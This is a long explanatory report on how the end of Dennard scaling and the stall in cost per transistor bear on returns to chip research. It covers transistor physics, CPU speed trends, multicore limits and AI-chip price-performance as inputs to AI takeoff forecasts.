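# The end of Dennard scaling and the stall in cost per transistor as evidence on returns to chip research

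## The two stalls and the question they raise

A computer chip is a piece of silicon with a very large number of transistors, electronic switches whose on and off states represent the ones and zeros of a computation. From the 1960s chipmakers kept making transistors smaller, and for about forty years the smaller ones were also faster and cheaper and used less power. In the mid-2000s most of the automatic gains in speed and power from shrinking stopped. After about 2012, by many accounts, most of the fall in cost per transistor stopped too. Chips still kept getting denser, and chips built for AI kept improving. Anyone forecasting how cheap computing will become, or what more chip research would achieve, has to decide what those two stalls mean.

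### Transistors, wafers and nodes

Chipmakers build transistors on a wafer, a disc of silicon now usually 300 mm across, and then saw the wafer into chips. The process has thousands of steps and can take more than three months from design to production, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a guide from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing chip patterns.

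Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm only design them and pay a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them. ASML's *How microchips are made* describes this division of labour. It affects the evidence on costs because a foundry's customers see a price per wafer that includes the foundry's profit, while Intel has released its internal costs only as an index with the dollar amounts removed.

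A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology. Each new node used to shrink the smallest feature a factory could reliably print by about 30 percent (Flamm, 2021, in *Measuring Moore's Law*). A square with sides 30 percent shorter has about half the area, so about twice as many transistors fitted on the same area of silicon.

Nodes are named after lengths in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Until the mid-1990s, the name gave the actual length of the transistor's gate, the part that controls the current. This length was also about half the spacing between the chip's finest wires. The journalist Samuel Moore describes in *The Node Is Nonsense* how the names stopped matching these lengths. Chipmakers first shrank the gate faster than everything else, so transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later the gates nearly stopped shrinking while the numbers in the names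 kept falling. Intel's 22 nm transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates, and half the wire spacing was 40 nm. IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law* quotes Mark Bohr of Intel admitting that he could not point to any one dimension that matched the name of the 32 nm node, although density was still doubling with each generation.

Node names do not match between companies either. Wong and Plummer (2023), in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, treat Intel's 10 nm node as roughly equivalent to the 7 nm nodes of TSMC and Samsung. Moving to the next node name also no longer means doubling the density. TSMC describes its 2 nm technology as offering a full node's benefit over 3 nm, with a little more than 1.15 times the chip density and either 15 percent more speed or 30 percent less power. Measuring progress therefore requires dates, densities and dollar figures, which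 a count of nodes does not provide.

### Four trends under one name

People use "Moore's law" for at least four different things.

In this report, "Moore's law" has only its original meaning, which concerns the number of transistors per chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that this number would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. By Samuel Moore's figures, the number grew about 15-million-fold in the half-century after Intel released its first microprocessor in 1971. That is nearly 24 doublings, or about one every two years. Over the same period the length of a transistor shrank by a factor of about 1,000, which makes room for a million times as many transistors in the same area. Larger chips and tighter layouts must account for the remaining factor of fifteen.

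For decades, transistor speed and power followed a separate rule called Dennard scaling. Under this rule, shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor makes it faster while the power per unit of chip area stays constant. While this held, a chipmaker could double the number of transistors on a given area and run them faster without the chip getting hotter.

Cost per transistor depends on the cost of processing an area of silicon and how much of that area each working transistor takes up. Each new node halved the area per transistor but raised the processing cost, which the industry brought back down every so often by moving to larger wafers. Flamm calculates that this combination, with a new node every two or three years, made transistors 20 to 30 percent cheaper each year. The last move to larger wafers came around 2002. Intel expected the next one, to 450 mm, at its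 22 nm node, but it had still not happened by 2020. Larger wafers made transistors cheaper without making them smaller, so the lack of a new wafer size pushed costs up without any change in the physics of the transistor.

The last trend is computing per dollar, or price-performance, which is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. It depends on all of the above and also on how designers use the transistors they have, so it can jump in a year when transistors get no cheaper. A central processing unit (CPU) has to handle any program, so much of its circuitry is idle or busy with bookkeeping during the repetitive arithmetic that AI needs. *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU offers the equivalent of 26 years of CPU improvement at the pace of Moore's law.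 *Defying Moore* similarly argues that specialised chips made with older 12 nm technology can outperform state-of-the-art 7 nm and 5 nm technology on deep-learning tasks.

### What happened, in order

Processor clock speeds, which set the pace of a chip's operations, rose quickly until about 2003 or 2004 and then stalled. Most accounts put the end of power scaling between 2004 and 2006. Denser chips were drawing more power per unit of area, and removing the heat required expensive cooling. Intel and others stopped pursuing faster clocks and instead put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only with software that programmers can split into parts that run at the same time.

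Transistors kept getting cheaper for some years after that. The generation after 28 nm, which companies called 22 nm or 20 nm, arrived around 2012, and Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained publicly that the usual savings had slowed or vanished. Nvidia and AMD acted on the complaint. Flamm notes that they skipped the new node for graphics chips and stayed at 28 nm from 2011 until 2016. Sources disagree about how flat costs became. In figures Intel published in 2015, its own cost per transistor was still falling. *China Chips and Moore's Law*, from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, lists TSMC's price per billion transistors as falling from $6.87 in 2004 to $2.46 in 2011, but then only to $1.74 by 2020.

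Intel also slowed its introduction of new nodes. It had released one about every two years from the mid-1990s to 2014, but the next took around five years. Chipmakers are still introducing new nodes. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in 2025 and plans the node it calls A14 for 2028.

Meanwhile, the cost of designing a chip rose. Flamm cites an estimate from the consultancy Gartner that an advanced design cost under $30 million at the 90 nm node in 2004 and $270 million at 16/14 nm ten years later. Cost-per-transistor figures usually exclude design costs. These costs matter little to a company that sells a hundred million copies of a chip, but for one that sells fifty thousand, they may determine whether the newer node is worth using.

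### Why models of AI and growth need a number

Some AI forecasts assume that research spending makes computing cheaper. A prominent one is the takeoff model that Tom Davidson built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The median across its simulations is about three years. In the model, developers get more out of their largest training run through better software, more spending, and hardware that does more arithmetic per dollar. Davidson predicts hardware progress with a semi-endogenous growth model, an economic model in which progress comes from research effort and each further improvement takes more of it.

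This sets up a loop. AI takes over some of the work of chip research, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. Their work makes computing cheaper, and cheaper computing allows more AI. If more research still improves chips substantially, the loop speeds up progress a lot. If it doesn't, even a large number of artificial researchers will make chips only slightly better, and any acceleration has to come from software or spending. The model needs an estimate of how much chips improve with more research, and the history of chips is the obvious source.

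There are two ways to express that number, and they can give opposite impressions of the same history. Research productivity is the yearly growth rate of a technology divided by research input, which is roughly the number of researchers that research spending could hire. The return to research is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose that transistor counts double every two years, while the number of researchers and the accumulated total of their work both double every ten. Research productivity then halves every decade, because the same rate of progress takes twice as many researchers, and this makes the field look nearly exhausted. But each doubling of accumulated research still yields five doublings of the transistor count, so the return stays constant at five.

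Suppose that progress slows, and transistor counts double only every four years. If accumulated research still doubles every ten years, the return has dropped from five to two and a half, and chips have become harder to improve. If accumulated research has also slowed, and doubles every twenty years, the return is still five. So to tell whether the return has fallen, we need to know how fast research grew as well as how fast chips improved.

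Another mismatch is that the stalls were in power per transistor and cost per transistor, while Davidson's model uses computing per dollar.

### Two readings of the stalls

On the diminishing-returns reading, the stalls mean that chip research now yields far less than it did. Flamm comes close to this view. He concludes that the historical decline in manufacturing cost has greatly weakened, expects computing costs to fall much more slowly than in the past, and suggests that software may become the main source of improvement. CSET's explanation is that each further step is a harder engineering problem as transistors approach a few atoms in width, and that the industry's spending on equipment and talent is growing at an unsustainable rate. Shrinking transistors once improved density, speed, power use and cost together, but engineers now have to make separate trade-offs for each. Lowering power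 use, for instance, sacrifices some speed and requires extra circuitry to switch off the idle parts of a chip.

On the closed-routes reading, all of those facts about shrinking are true but don't generalise. Dennard scaling and cheaper transistors were two routes to better chips. When a route closed, engineers moved to others, so a model that extrapolates from the closed one uses the wrong series. In IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*, H.-S. Philip Wong, an engineer at Stanford, flatly rejects the belief that device technology is over. He had an interest in saying so, since he was also a vice president of research at TSMC, and Samuel Moore reports that he and his colleagues worried that their field was losing its best students. Still, the alternatives are specific enough to check. Paolo Gargini, a veteran of Intel who leads the industry's technology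 roadmap, expected printing to reach its limit around 2029 and density to keep rising after that through stacked layers of transistors.

*The Pace of Progress 4 Years Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also lends some support to this reading. It reports that the roadmap has pushed back several milestones for shrinking, and that the roadmap attributes the delays partly to advanced packaging, in which several chips are joined closely together, making shrinking less necessary. The post offers this interpretation tentatively. If it is right, a measure can stall because engineers found a better option, and the stall is then weak evidence of how hard the old approach had become.

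Much of the evidence fits both readings, including flat clock speeds, rising design costs and falling research productivity. In the invented example, research productivity fell even though the return stayed the same.

The two readings imply different trends in computing per dollar. If research now yields far less than it used to, growth in computing per dollar should slow within a few years of each stall, even while research input keeps growing. The slowdown should appear in memory and graphics chips as well as CPUs. The return to research measured since 2005 should be well below the return before then. Researchers would still find new ways to improve chips, but each would tend to cost more than the last and bring a smaller gain.

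If the stalls ended only particular ways of improving chips, the affected series should break at a date that an identifiable cause explains, while price-performance stays near its old trend or dips and recovers. Research money should have moved to areas where progress continued, such as packaging and chip architecture. Engineers should also have overcome earlier limits in much the same way. Progress of this kind may well be uneven. Samuel Moore reports that the density of connections between processor and memory rose in jumps as new packaging methods arrived. If computing per dollar behaves like that, a few flat years are weak evidence either way.

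If price-performance held its trend after 2012 because buyers moved their AI work from CPUs to specialised AI chips, the trend is weaker evidence for the closed-routes reading than it first appears. A buyer can make that move only once for a given kind of calculation, and some of the gain came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, which cannot go on for long because a number needs at least one bit. The trend could therefore have held while the industry used up one-time gains, in which case diminishing returns were only postponed. A fairer test compares each generation of AI chip with the previous one, at the same numerical precision, after the switch from CPUs.

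## Device physics of the end of Dennard scaling

Dennard scaling is named after Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer who worked out with his colleagues how to shrink a transistor without impairing its operation. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues' *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974) contains the rule that the industry later relied on and an early warning of where it would fail.

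In the type of transistor they studied, which chips still use, current flows from a contact called the source to another called the drain through a strip of silicon called the channel. The gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. A voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel and lets current flow. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on.

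Moving the source and drain closer together without changing anything else lets the drain's electric field reach further into the channel, so the threshold voltage drops and the gate loses control of the current. Dennard and colleagues avoided this by dividing the transistor's length, width, insulator thickness and voltages by the same factor. They also multiplied the concentration of doping atoms, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, by that factor. Voltage divided by distance then stays the same throughout the device, so the electric field is unchanged and the small transistor behaves like the large one. To check this, they made transistors with insulators 100 nm and 20 nm thick. The measured current curves matched closely once they rescaled voltage and current by a factor of five.

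### The rules, starting from switching power

The gate and the wiring attached to it store charge, as a capacitor does. Each time a transistor's input goes up and comes back down, the circuit fills and empties this store and loses energy equal to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. If this happens f times a second, the power is

P = C × V² × f

This is the standard textbook formula. Kogge (2011) derives the scaling rules from it in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, a lecture at the University of Notre Dame. Most transistors in a working chip switch in only some clock cycles, which multiplies the power by a fraction but does not affect comparisons between generations.

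One process node, in the old sense, shrinks every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 of their previous values. The gate's area falls to 0.49 and the insulator's thickness to 0.7, so the capacitance falls to 0.49 / 0.7, or 0.7. The voltage squared falls to 0.49. The time needed to charge the gate is the capacitance times the voltage divided by the current. All three have fallen to 0.7, so the time has too, and the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. Power per transistor is therefore 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half its previous value. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so power density stays the same.

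If the voltage stays fixed, the capacitance still falls to 0.7 but the saving from V² disappears.

| Change over one generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit area | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
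| Power density | 1 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

So power density doubles each generation if designers keep raising the clock speed as before, and still rises by about 40 percent if they hold it constant. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) also found this doubling in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*. One of Kogge's tables shows a steeper rise, nearly threefold per generation, because a smaller transistor at an unchanged voltage carries more current and could in principle switch twice as fast. Dennard, Cai and Kumar expected the stronger fields and stray resistance to cancel that extra speed.

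### Why the voltage stopped falling

The scaling rules require both the supply voltage and the threshold voltage to fall. In the simple formula that Kogge uses, the current through a switched-on transistor depends on the square of the gap between them. Suppose the supply is 1 volt and the threshold is 0.3 volts. If a shrink lowers the supply to 0.7 volts and the threshold to 0.21, the transistor gets 1.43 times faster, as above. If the threshold stays at 0.3 volts, the gap narrows from 0.7 volts to 0.4 and the new transistor is about 5 percent slower than the old one, so lowering the supply is only attractive if the threshold falls too.

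Lowering the threshold is a problem because a transistor never turns off completely. The electrons in the source have a spread of thermal energies, so even when the gate is off, a few have enough energy to get over the barrier between source and drain. Lowering the threshold lowers this barrier, and the number of electrons that can cross rises exponentially.

The steepness of that exponential depends on temperature through kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge on an electron. At room temperature (300 kelvin), kT/q is about 26 millivolts. Multiplying it by the natural logarithm of 10, which is about 2.3, gives the smallest change in gate voltage that can change the current tenfold, about 60 millivolts. This minimum assumes that the gate controls the barrier perfectly, and real transistors need more. It also rises with temperature, reaching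 74 millivolts at 100 °C.

Cutting the threshold by 100 millivolts at the ideal room-temperature rate therefore multiplies leakage by 10^(100/60), or about 46. Dennard, Cai and Kumar equate 100 millivolts with a tenfold change in leakage on a real chip running hot. The multiplier is smaller because the slope is gentler, but a hot chip also leaks far more before the cut.

A tenfold rise in leakage is harmless if leakage is a thousandth of the power budget, but by the mid-2000s its share was much larger. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues from Stanford, Intel and IBM considered how to choose the supply and threshold voltages to minimize total power at a given speed. Citing earlier work, they put leakage at that optimum at about 30 percent of switching power. A chip at the optimum that uses 100 watts for switching would therefore lose 30 watts to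 leakage. Lowering its threshold by another 100 millivolts while it is hot, with nothing else changed, would raise leakage to 300 watts.

Threshold voltage has no fixed physical minimum, but each cut increases leakage by an amount that physics determines. Designers had already lowered it to the point where further gains in speed were not worth the added leakage. According to Dennard, Cai and Kumar, high-performance chips were at this point in the 90 nm generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering both the supply and threshold voltages further would have raised total power for the same performance.

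### Tunnelling through the gate

The insulator under the gate caused a separate leak. It had to get thinner as the rest of the transistor shrank, because a thin insulator lets the gate control the channel more strongly than the drain does. Dennard, Cai and Kumar estimated that its effective thickness had shrunk about a hundredfold since the early 1970s. By the 2000s it was about four atomic layers thick, according to Kogge.

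At that thickness electrons can tunnel through the insulator, even though they lack the energy to climb over the barrier. Current then flows into the gate, which should draw current only while charging. Horowitz and colleagues reported that leakage from source to drain was still larger in most devices of the time, but tunnelling did end the thinning of silicon dioxide. Dennard, Cai and Kumar wrote in 2006 that insulator scaling was over unless a new material succeeded, and one did from 2007. A new material could help because tunnelling depends on the layer's physical thickness, while the gate's control also depends on what the layer is made of, but no insulator can lower the 60 millivolts.

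### How designers used up the thermal margin

The worked example assumes that clock speed rises only as much as transistor speed. According to Horowitz and colleagues, however, designers roughly doubled processor frequency each generation, where the scaling rules allowed a factor of 1.4. Much of the difference came from deeper pipelines. A pipeline divides the handling of an instruction into stages, and a deeper one has shorter stages, with fewer transistors switching one after another, so the clock can run faster even if each transistor is no quicker. Each clock tick still uses power, so if voltage falls exactly as the rules require but frequency doubles, power density rises by a factor of 0.7 × 0.49 × 2 × 2.04, or about 1.4, per generation.

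The industry had not followed the voltage rule consistently either. Supply voltage stayed at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Chipmakers could keep it there because they had just moved from the older nMOS circuit style to CMOS, in which a similar processor used about a tenth of the power. The voltage began to fall in step with feature size only at the 0.5 micrometre generation and had nearly stopped falling by the 130 nm generation, so Dennard scaling in the strict sense held for around ten years.

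Horowitz and colleagues report that power density rose thirtyfold even while voltage scaling was roughly ideal, and they attribute the rise in power mainly to the techniques designers used to get more performance. Thirtyfold is nearly five doublings, and by the arithmetic in the table, power density doubles with each generation of shrinking at a fixed voltage if clocks rise 1.43 times. If the chip industry had kept power density flat during the earlier period, its processors would have been slower, but it could then have gone on shrinking transistors this way for almost five generations before reaching the same power density. The date of the stall was therefore partly a result of design choices. Some of the speed gained before 2004 came from using up thermal margin, which designers could do only once, so comparing clock speeds before and after 2004 will exaggerate how much device research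 had slowed.

### The cancellation of Tejas

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a server chip built on the same design. eWeek quoted a spokesman who said the two chips were unnecessary because Intel could bring out dual-core processors sooner than planned. This public explanation had little to do with heat.

Other statements from the time gave heat a larger role. Paul Otellini, Intel's president, attributed the change of direction to "thermal considerations" and said the company would otherwise have run into a power wall, since nobody could ship desktop processors at 150 watts (CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*). Intel did not comment on the power use of Tejas itself, but CRN cited unconfirmed accounts of around 100 watts. Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, declared that "classical scaling is dead", according to *Intel's Big Shift After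 Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), the Kurzweil Library's summary of a *New York Times* report. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) reported that Intel also dropped a 4 GHz Pentium in October, when its fastest processor ran at 3.6 GHz.

In R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*, the analyst Nathan Brookwood asked at the time whether Intel was moving because multi-core chips looked better or because the other path looked worse. The power formula suggests that the two reasons are hard to separate once heat is the constraint, because the power a dual-core design saves is the extra power a fast single core uses. Two cores at half the frequency can do the work of one at full frequency if the task divides evenly, and slower circuits tolerate a lower supply voltage. If the supply voltage can drop by 20 percent, V² drops to 0.64 of its original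 value, and the pair does the same work for about a third less power.

Intel moved the engineers working on Tejas and Jayhawk to the dual-core projects. This immediate shift fits the closed-routes reading, under which research effort should move from a blocked path to an open one. One company's reassignment does not show whether the new path was as productive as the old one.

### Early warnings

The original paper by Dennard and colleagues did discuss leakage, although its table of scaling results leaves leakage out of the power figures. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law*, a short reference entry, repeats the common but mistaken belief that the paper ignored it. Dennard and colleagues identified the transistor's behaviour below its threshold as the one area where the device fails to scale, because the rate at which current falls off there depends on absolute temperature. They considered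 cooling the chip by the same factor as the shrink, but this would have changed how easily electrons move through the channel and upset the other scaling rules. For devices at room temperature, they wrote, "one must accept the fact that the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They were concerned with memory chips that store each bit as a small charge, which leakage drains away, and did not forecast a heat problem in processors.

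Davari, Dennard and Shahidi's *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power* (1995) set out guidelines for the next ten years, a period that ended close to the cancellation of Tejas. It treated the threshold voltage's failure to scale as a trade-off between performance and power, and focused on the choice of supply voltage. By 1998, Tiwari, Singh and colleagues at Intel were warning that the growing speed and complexity of processors were raising power faster than lower voltage and smaller features reduced it. *MOS Scaling* (1998), published in Intel's technical journal, stated that the previous decade's trends would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to maintain without new ways of improving the device.

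Intel still had Tejas on its schedule in 2004. No one could predict from the slope of the leakage curve alone the year in which leakage would become too high to tolerate, because that also depended on clock speeds, cooling and what buyers would accept.

This history partly supports each reading. The paper that introduced the scaling rule also described its limit, which was a property of the device from the start and not a result of researchers running out of ideas. But the industry had thirty years' notice and still had no replacement switch ready for production in 2004. That notice was less useful than it sounds, because at 5 volts the supply had a long way to fall and leakage was negligible, so nobody had much commercial reason to look for a replacement until the late 1990s.

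### Diminishing returns or one exhausted source

The 60-millivolt limit comes from how heat spreads the energies of electrons. Better transistor shapes can bring a real device closer to the limit but not below it. Ten times as many engineers working on the same transistor at the same temperature would face the same limit. A growth model in which more research always brings some improvement therefore does not describe this quantity, though it may describe chips as a whole.

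Cooling lowers the floor in proportion to absolute temperature. Dennard, Cai and Kumar describe test circuits redesigned to run at −50 °C that used about 2.5 times less energy at the same speed, not counting the power for refrigeration. But to keep following the full 1974 rules this way, absolute temperature would have to fall to 0.7 of its previous value each generation. Starting from 300 kelvin, it would reach 72 kelvin after four generations, which is below the boiling point of liquid nitrogen.

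Chips of the mid-2000s also ran at higher voltages than the floor alone required. Uneven manufacturing made leakage vary tenfold from one chip to another, so designers set threshold voltages about 100 millivolts higher than they otherwise would have. Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated that removing this variation would roughly halve the energy per operation at the same performance. Research on the ordinary transistor could therefore still yield one halving, but the old scaling rules had cut energy per operation by more than half in every generation.

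Under full Dennard scaling, each generation cut the energy of a switching event, CV², to 0.34 of its former value. With voltage fixed, it falls only to 0.7, which is exactly a third of the old gain when counted in doublings of efficiency. The actual loss was smaller because the industry had never fully followed the scaling rules. Kogge's estimates of how quickly voltage fell with feature size before and after 2004 imply that each later generation brought a little under 60 percent of the energy gain of an earlier one. Trend lines in the 2026 Shape of Code blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* show switching energy falling by about 40 percent a year at first and then by about 20 percent. The post attributes the change to the slower fall in voltage, but longer gaps between generations would have the same effect on a yearly figure.

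If each generation required the same proportional increase in accumulated research as before, the return to research on switching energy fell by roughly the same fraction. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but only in one property of one component. In 2005, Horowitz and colleagues similarly wondered whether ever shorter channels would keep bringing "strong returns".

Extending it to computing in general also requires assuming that nothing else could supply the missing gain, and the same paper contains evidence against that. Commercial processors of the previous twenty years differed more than tenfold in energy per operation, even after adjustment for differences in manufacturing technology. Reformulating a problem so that it needs less computation could reduce energy use by orders of magnitude, more than any other method the paper considered, and specialised hardware could improve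 energy and speed together. These savings come from the organisation of circuits and software, which the 60 millivolt limit does not directly affect.

They also saw limits to these approaches. They wrote that many of the techniques that save energy without reducing speed were already in use. Parallelism has diminishing returns, because each doubling of the number of units saves less energy than the one before, until the voltage is so low that further units save nothing. Specialised hardware is useful only for the work that suits it.

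Voltage fell quickly and then suddenly stopped falling, for a known physical reason. This looks much more like one source of improvement running out than like a field gradually becoming exhausted. Under the 1974 rules, lower voltage alone halved the energy of each switching event every generation. To keep computing per watt improving at the pace those rules set, circuit design, packaging and specialisation would have to supply another factor of two per generation, on top of what they were already contributing.

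## Measured speed, energy use and price-performance since 2004

After 2004, ordinary processors improved much more slowly than before, while graphics and AI chips kept improving quickly on the narrower work they are built for. Designers can use some sources of this faster improvement only once, so its value as evidence about chip research depends on where it came from.

### Ordinary processors

SPEC, an industry consortium, publishes sets of test programs that computer makers run on their machines. The integer tests include compiling code, compressing video and searching gene sequences. The floating-point tests, which rely heavily on arithmetic with fractions, include weather prediction and fluid dynamics. Flamm used the scores to measure how quickly Intel desktop processors improved. SPEC replaced the programs in 2000 and 2006, and Flamm estimated growth separately for each version.

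| Period | Integer speed, growth per year | Implied doubling time | Floating-point speed, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 1.5 years | 64% |
| End of 2000–2004 | 33–34% | 2.4 years | 33–34% |
| 2005–2016 | 17% | 4.4 years | 25% |

At 58 percent a year, integer speed would have risen about 150-fold between 2005 and 2016. At 17 percent it rose less than sixfold.

Part of this slowdown came before the power wall. Clock speeds were still climbing between 2000 and 2003, yet growth in both kinds of score had already almost halved. The 1990s also look unusual in a longer series. Pillai, in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, tracked Intel and AMD processors and found that performance grew 28 percent a year from 1971 to 1989, 50 percent from 1990 to 2000, and 23 percent from 2001 to 2008. The slowdown is mild compared with growth in the 1970s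 and 1980s. The gains of the 1990s also used up thermal margin, so that decade is a poor baseline for the normal returns to chip research.

Pillai attributes the fast decade to new manufacturing equipment arriving sooner. In Pillai's account, the slowdown came because processor companies got less speed out of each extra transistor, even though equipment makers kept making smaller transistors possible.

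### More cores and Amdahl's law

After 2004 those companies spent many of their extra transistors on additional cores. The SPEC scores above measure speed on a single task, so the additional cores raise them only a little. SPEC has other tests that run many copies of a program at once, as a busy server does, but a desktop user is usually waiting for one program.

Amdahl's law limits what extra cores can do for that program. If a fraction p of the work can be split among n cores and the rest has to run on one, the program speeds up by a factor of

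1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a job takes 100 minutes on one core and 90 of those minutes can be split among cores, four cores finish it in 10 + 22.5 = 32.5 minutes, about three times as fast. Sixteen cores need 15.6 minutes and thirty-two need 12.8, so that doubling raises the speed by only 22 percent. The time can't fall below ten minutes with any number of cores, because the remaining ten minutes of work can't be split.

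Programmers can rewrite software so that more of it can run in parallel, but Flamm notes that this costs more than buying the faster hardware that each new node used to provide.

Neural networks largely avoid this problem because most of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip can do many of these multiplications at the same time. If 99.9 percent of a job can be split among cores, a thousand cores can do it about 500 times as fast as one.

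### The dark silicon forecast

Heat can limit a chip even when its work can be split almost perfectly. Hardavellas (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon*, noted that transistor counts had risen tenfold in a decade while supply voltage fell by only 30 percent. If the whole increase had come from shrinking transistors, Dennard's rules would have required voltage to fall by 68 percent. A chip with far more transistors at not much less than the old voltage may overheat if they all run at once. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part of the chip that has to stay off.

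Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, forecast how large this part would become. They combined a model of how transistors would improve with models of single cores and of chips with many cores. They then searched for the fastest design for each of a set of parallel test programs, with the chip's area and power held fixed, over five generations and under two sets of assumptions about transistors.

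In one version of their abstract, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues projected that even the best designs would leave 25 percent of the chip switched off at 22 nm and more than 70 percent at 8 nm. Flamm cites a later version in which the share is up to 50 percent by 2018. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also predicted that highly parallel programs would run only 7.9 times as fast by 2024, and described a "24X gap" from the expected doubling in each generation. Five doublings make 32, so the 24 is the difference between 32 and 7.9, while the ratio between them is about four.

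The forecast was right about the mechanism. By 2018, according to Flamm, PCs running all their cores hard were reaching their thermal limit and then slowing the clock or idling some cores. But slowing the clock is an alternative to switching cores off. Running every core at half speed takes no more switching power than running half of them at full speed, and less if the voltage also drops. A chip can therefore be at its power limit with every core running, which makes the predicted idle shares hard to check. Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) objected to the forecast in the year it appeared, in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*.

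The speed forecast looks too low for graphics chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, lists a peak of 1.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second for Nvidia's GTX 580 graphics card of 2010 and 83 trillion for its RTX 4090 of 2022, a 52-fold increase. Peak speeds overstate a chip's performance because they exclude the time it spends waiting for data. Chip designers also exceeded the fixed power budget that the forecast assumed. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, compared with the 150 watts that Intel's president had ruled out for desktop processors. Data centres can use cooling systems that are impractical for a desktop computer.

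### Computing per watt

Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the observation that computations per unit of electricity doubled about every 1.6 years from the 1940s, or grew by about 55 percent a year. Koomey's later work put the doubling time after 2000 at about 2.6 years, or growth of about 30 percent a year.

AI chips have probably done a little better. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measures 16-bit operations per second per watt on the chips' special circuits for matrix arithmetic. Growth of 40 percent a year means a doubling about every two years. Epoch AI's newer overview also gives 40 percent, but it lists a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29 percent. It adds that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, or 32 percent more each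 year. Both chips have the matrix circuits, so this comparison leaves out the one-time gain from introducing them.

If growth rates for whole computers and for AI chips are comparable at all, AI chips have improved faster than ordinary computers did after their slowdown, but not as fast as ordinary computers did before it.

### Computing per dollar

The latest estimate of price-performance covers 24 AI chips sold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI weighted the chips by how much buyers spent on them and found that price-performance grew 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard still listed this figure in November 2026.

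The estimate counts bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a chip usually scores no better for using less precise numbers. This makes the estimate a much fairer comparison between generations than a count of operations.

Price-performance rose by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend fitted to a period with one big change of chip generation is unreliable, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 percent a year.

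The figures below for Nvidia's chips come from Epoch AI's data. Speeds are for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, and bit-operations per dollar are relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Release | Trillion operations per second | Bit-operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 120 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 310 | 0.63 (early 2023) |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 0.80 (early 2023), 1.00 (late 2025) |
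| GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1.76 (late 2025) |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 2.33 (late 2025) |

A GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on this measure. But Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explains in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) that a Blackwell chip consists of two dies, separate pieces of silicon that work as one processor. Each die is only about 26 percent faster than an H100's single die.

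The table also implies that a GB200 costs about 1.4 times as much as an H100. More than half of the gain in price-performance therefore came from a lower price per die rather than a faster die. Better engineering may have lowered the price, but Nvidia's margins are relatively high, and it could also have lowered the price by accepting a smaller margin per die, which requires no invention.

The GB300 scores a third higher than the GB200, although the two have the same 16-bit speed. The most likely explanation is that the GB300's 4-bit arithmetic is more than four times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic. If so, using numbers with fewer bits has raised even this measure.

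Over a longer period, growth looks slower but steady. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32 percent a year. Its earlier estimate for leading chips was 30 percent a year. AI chips did not show the slowdown that the diminishing-returns reading predicts after transistor costs stopped falling. However, the series starts at about the time those costs stopped falling, so it cannot show whether growth was faster before.

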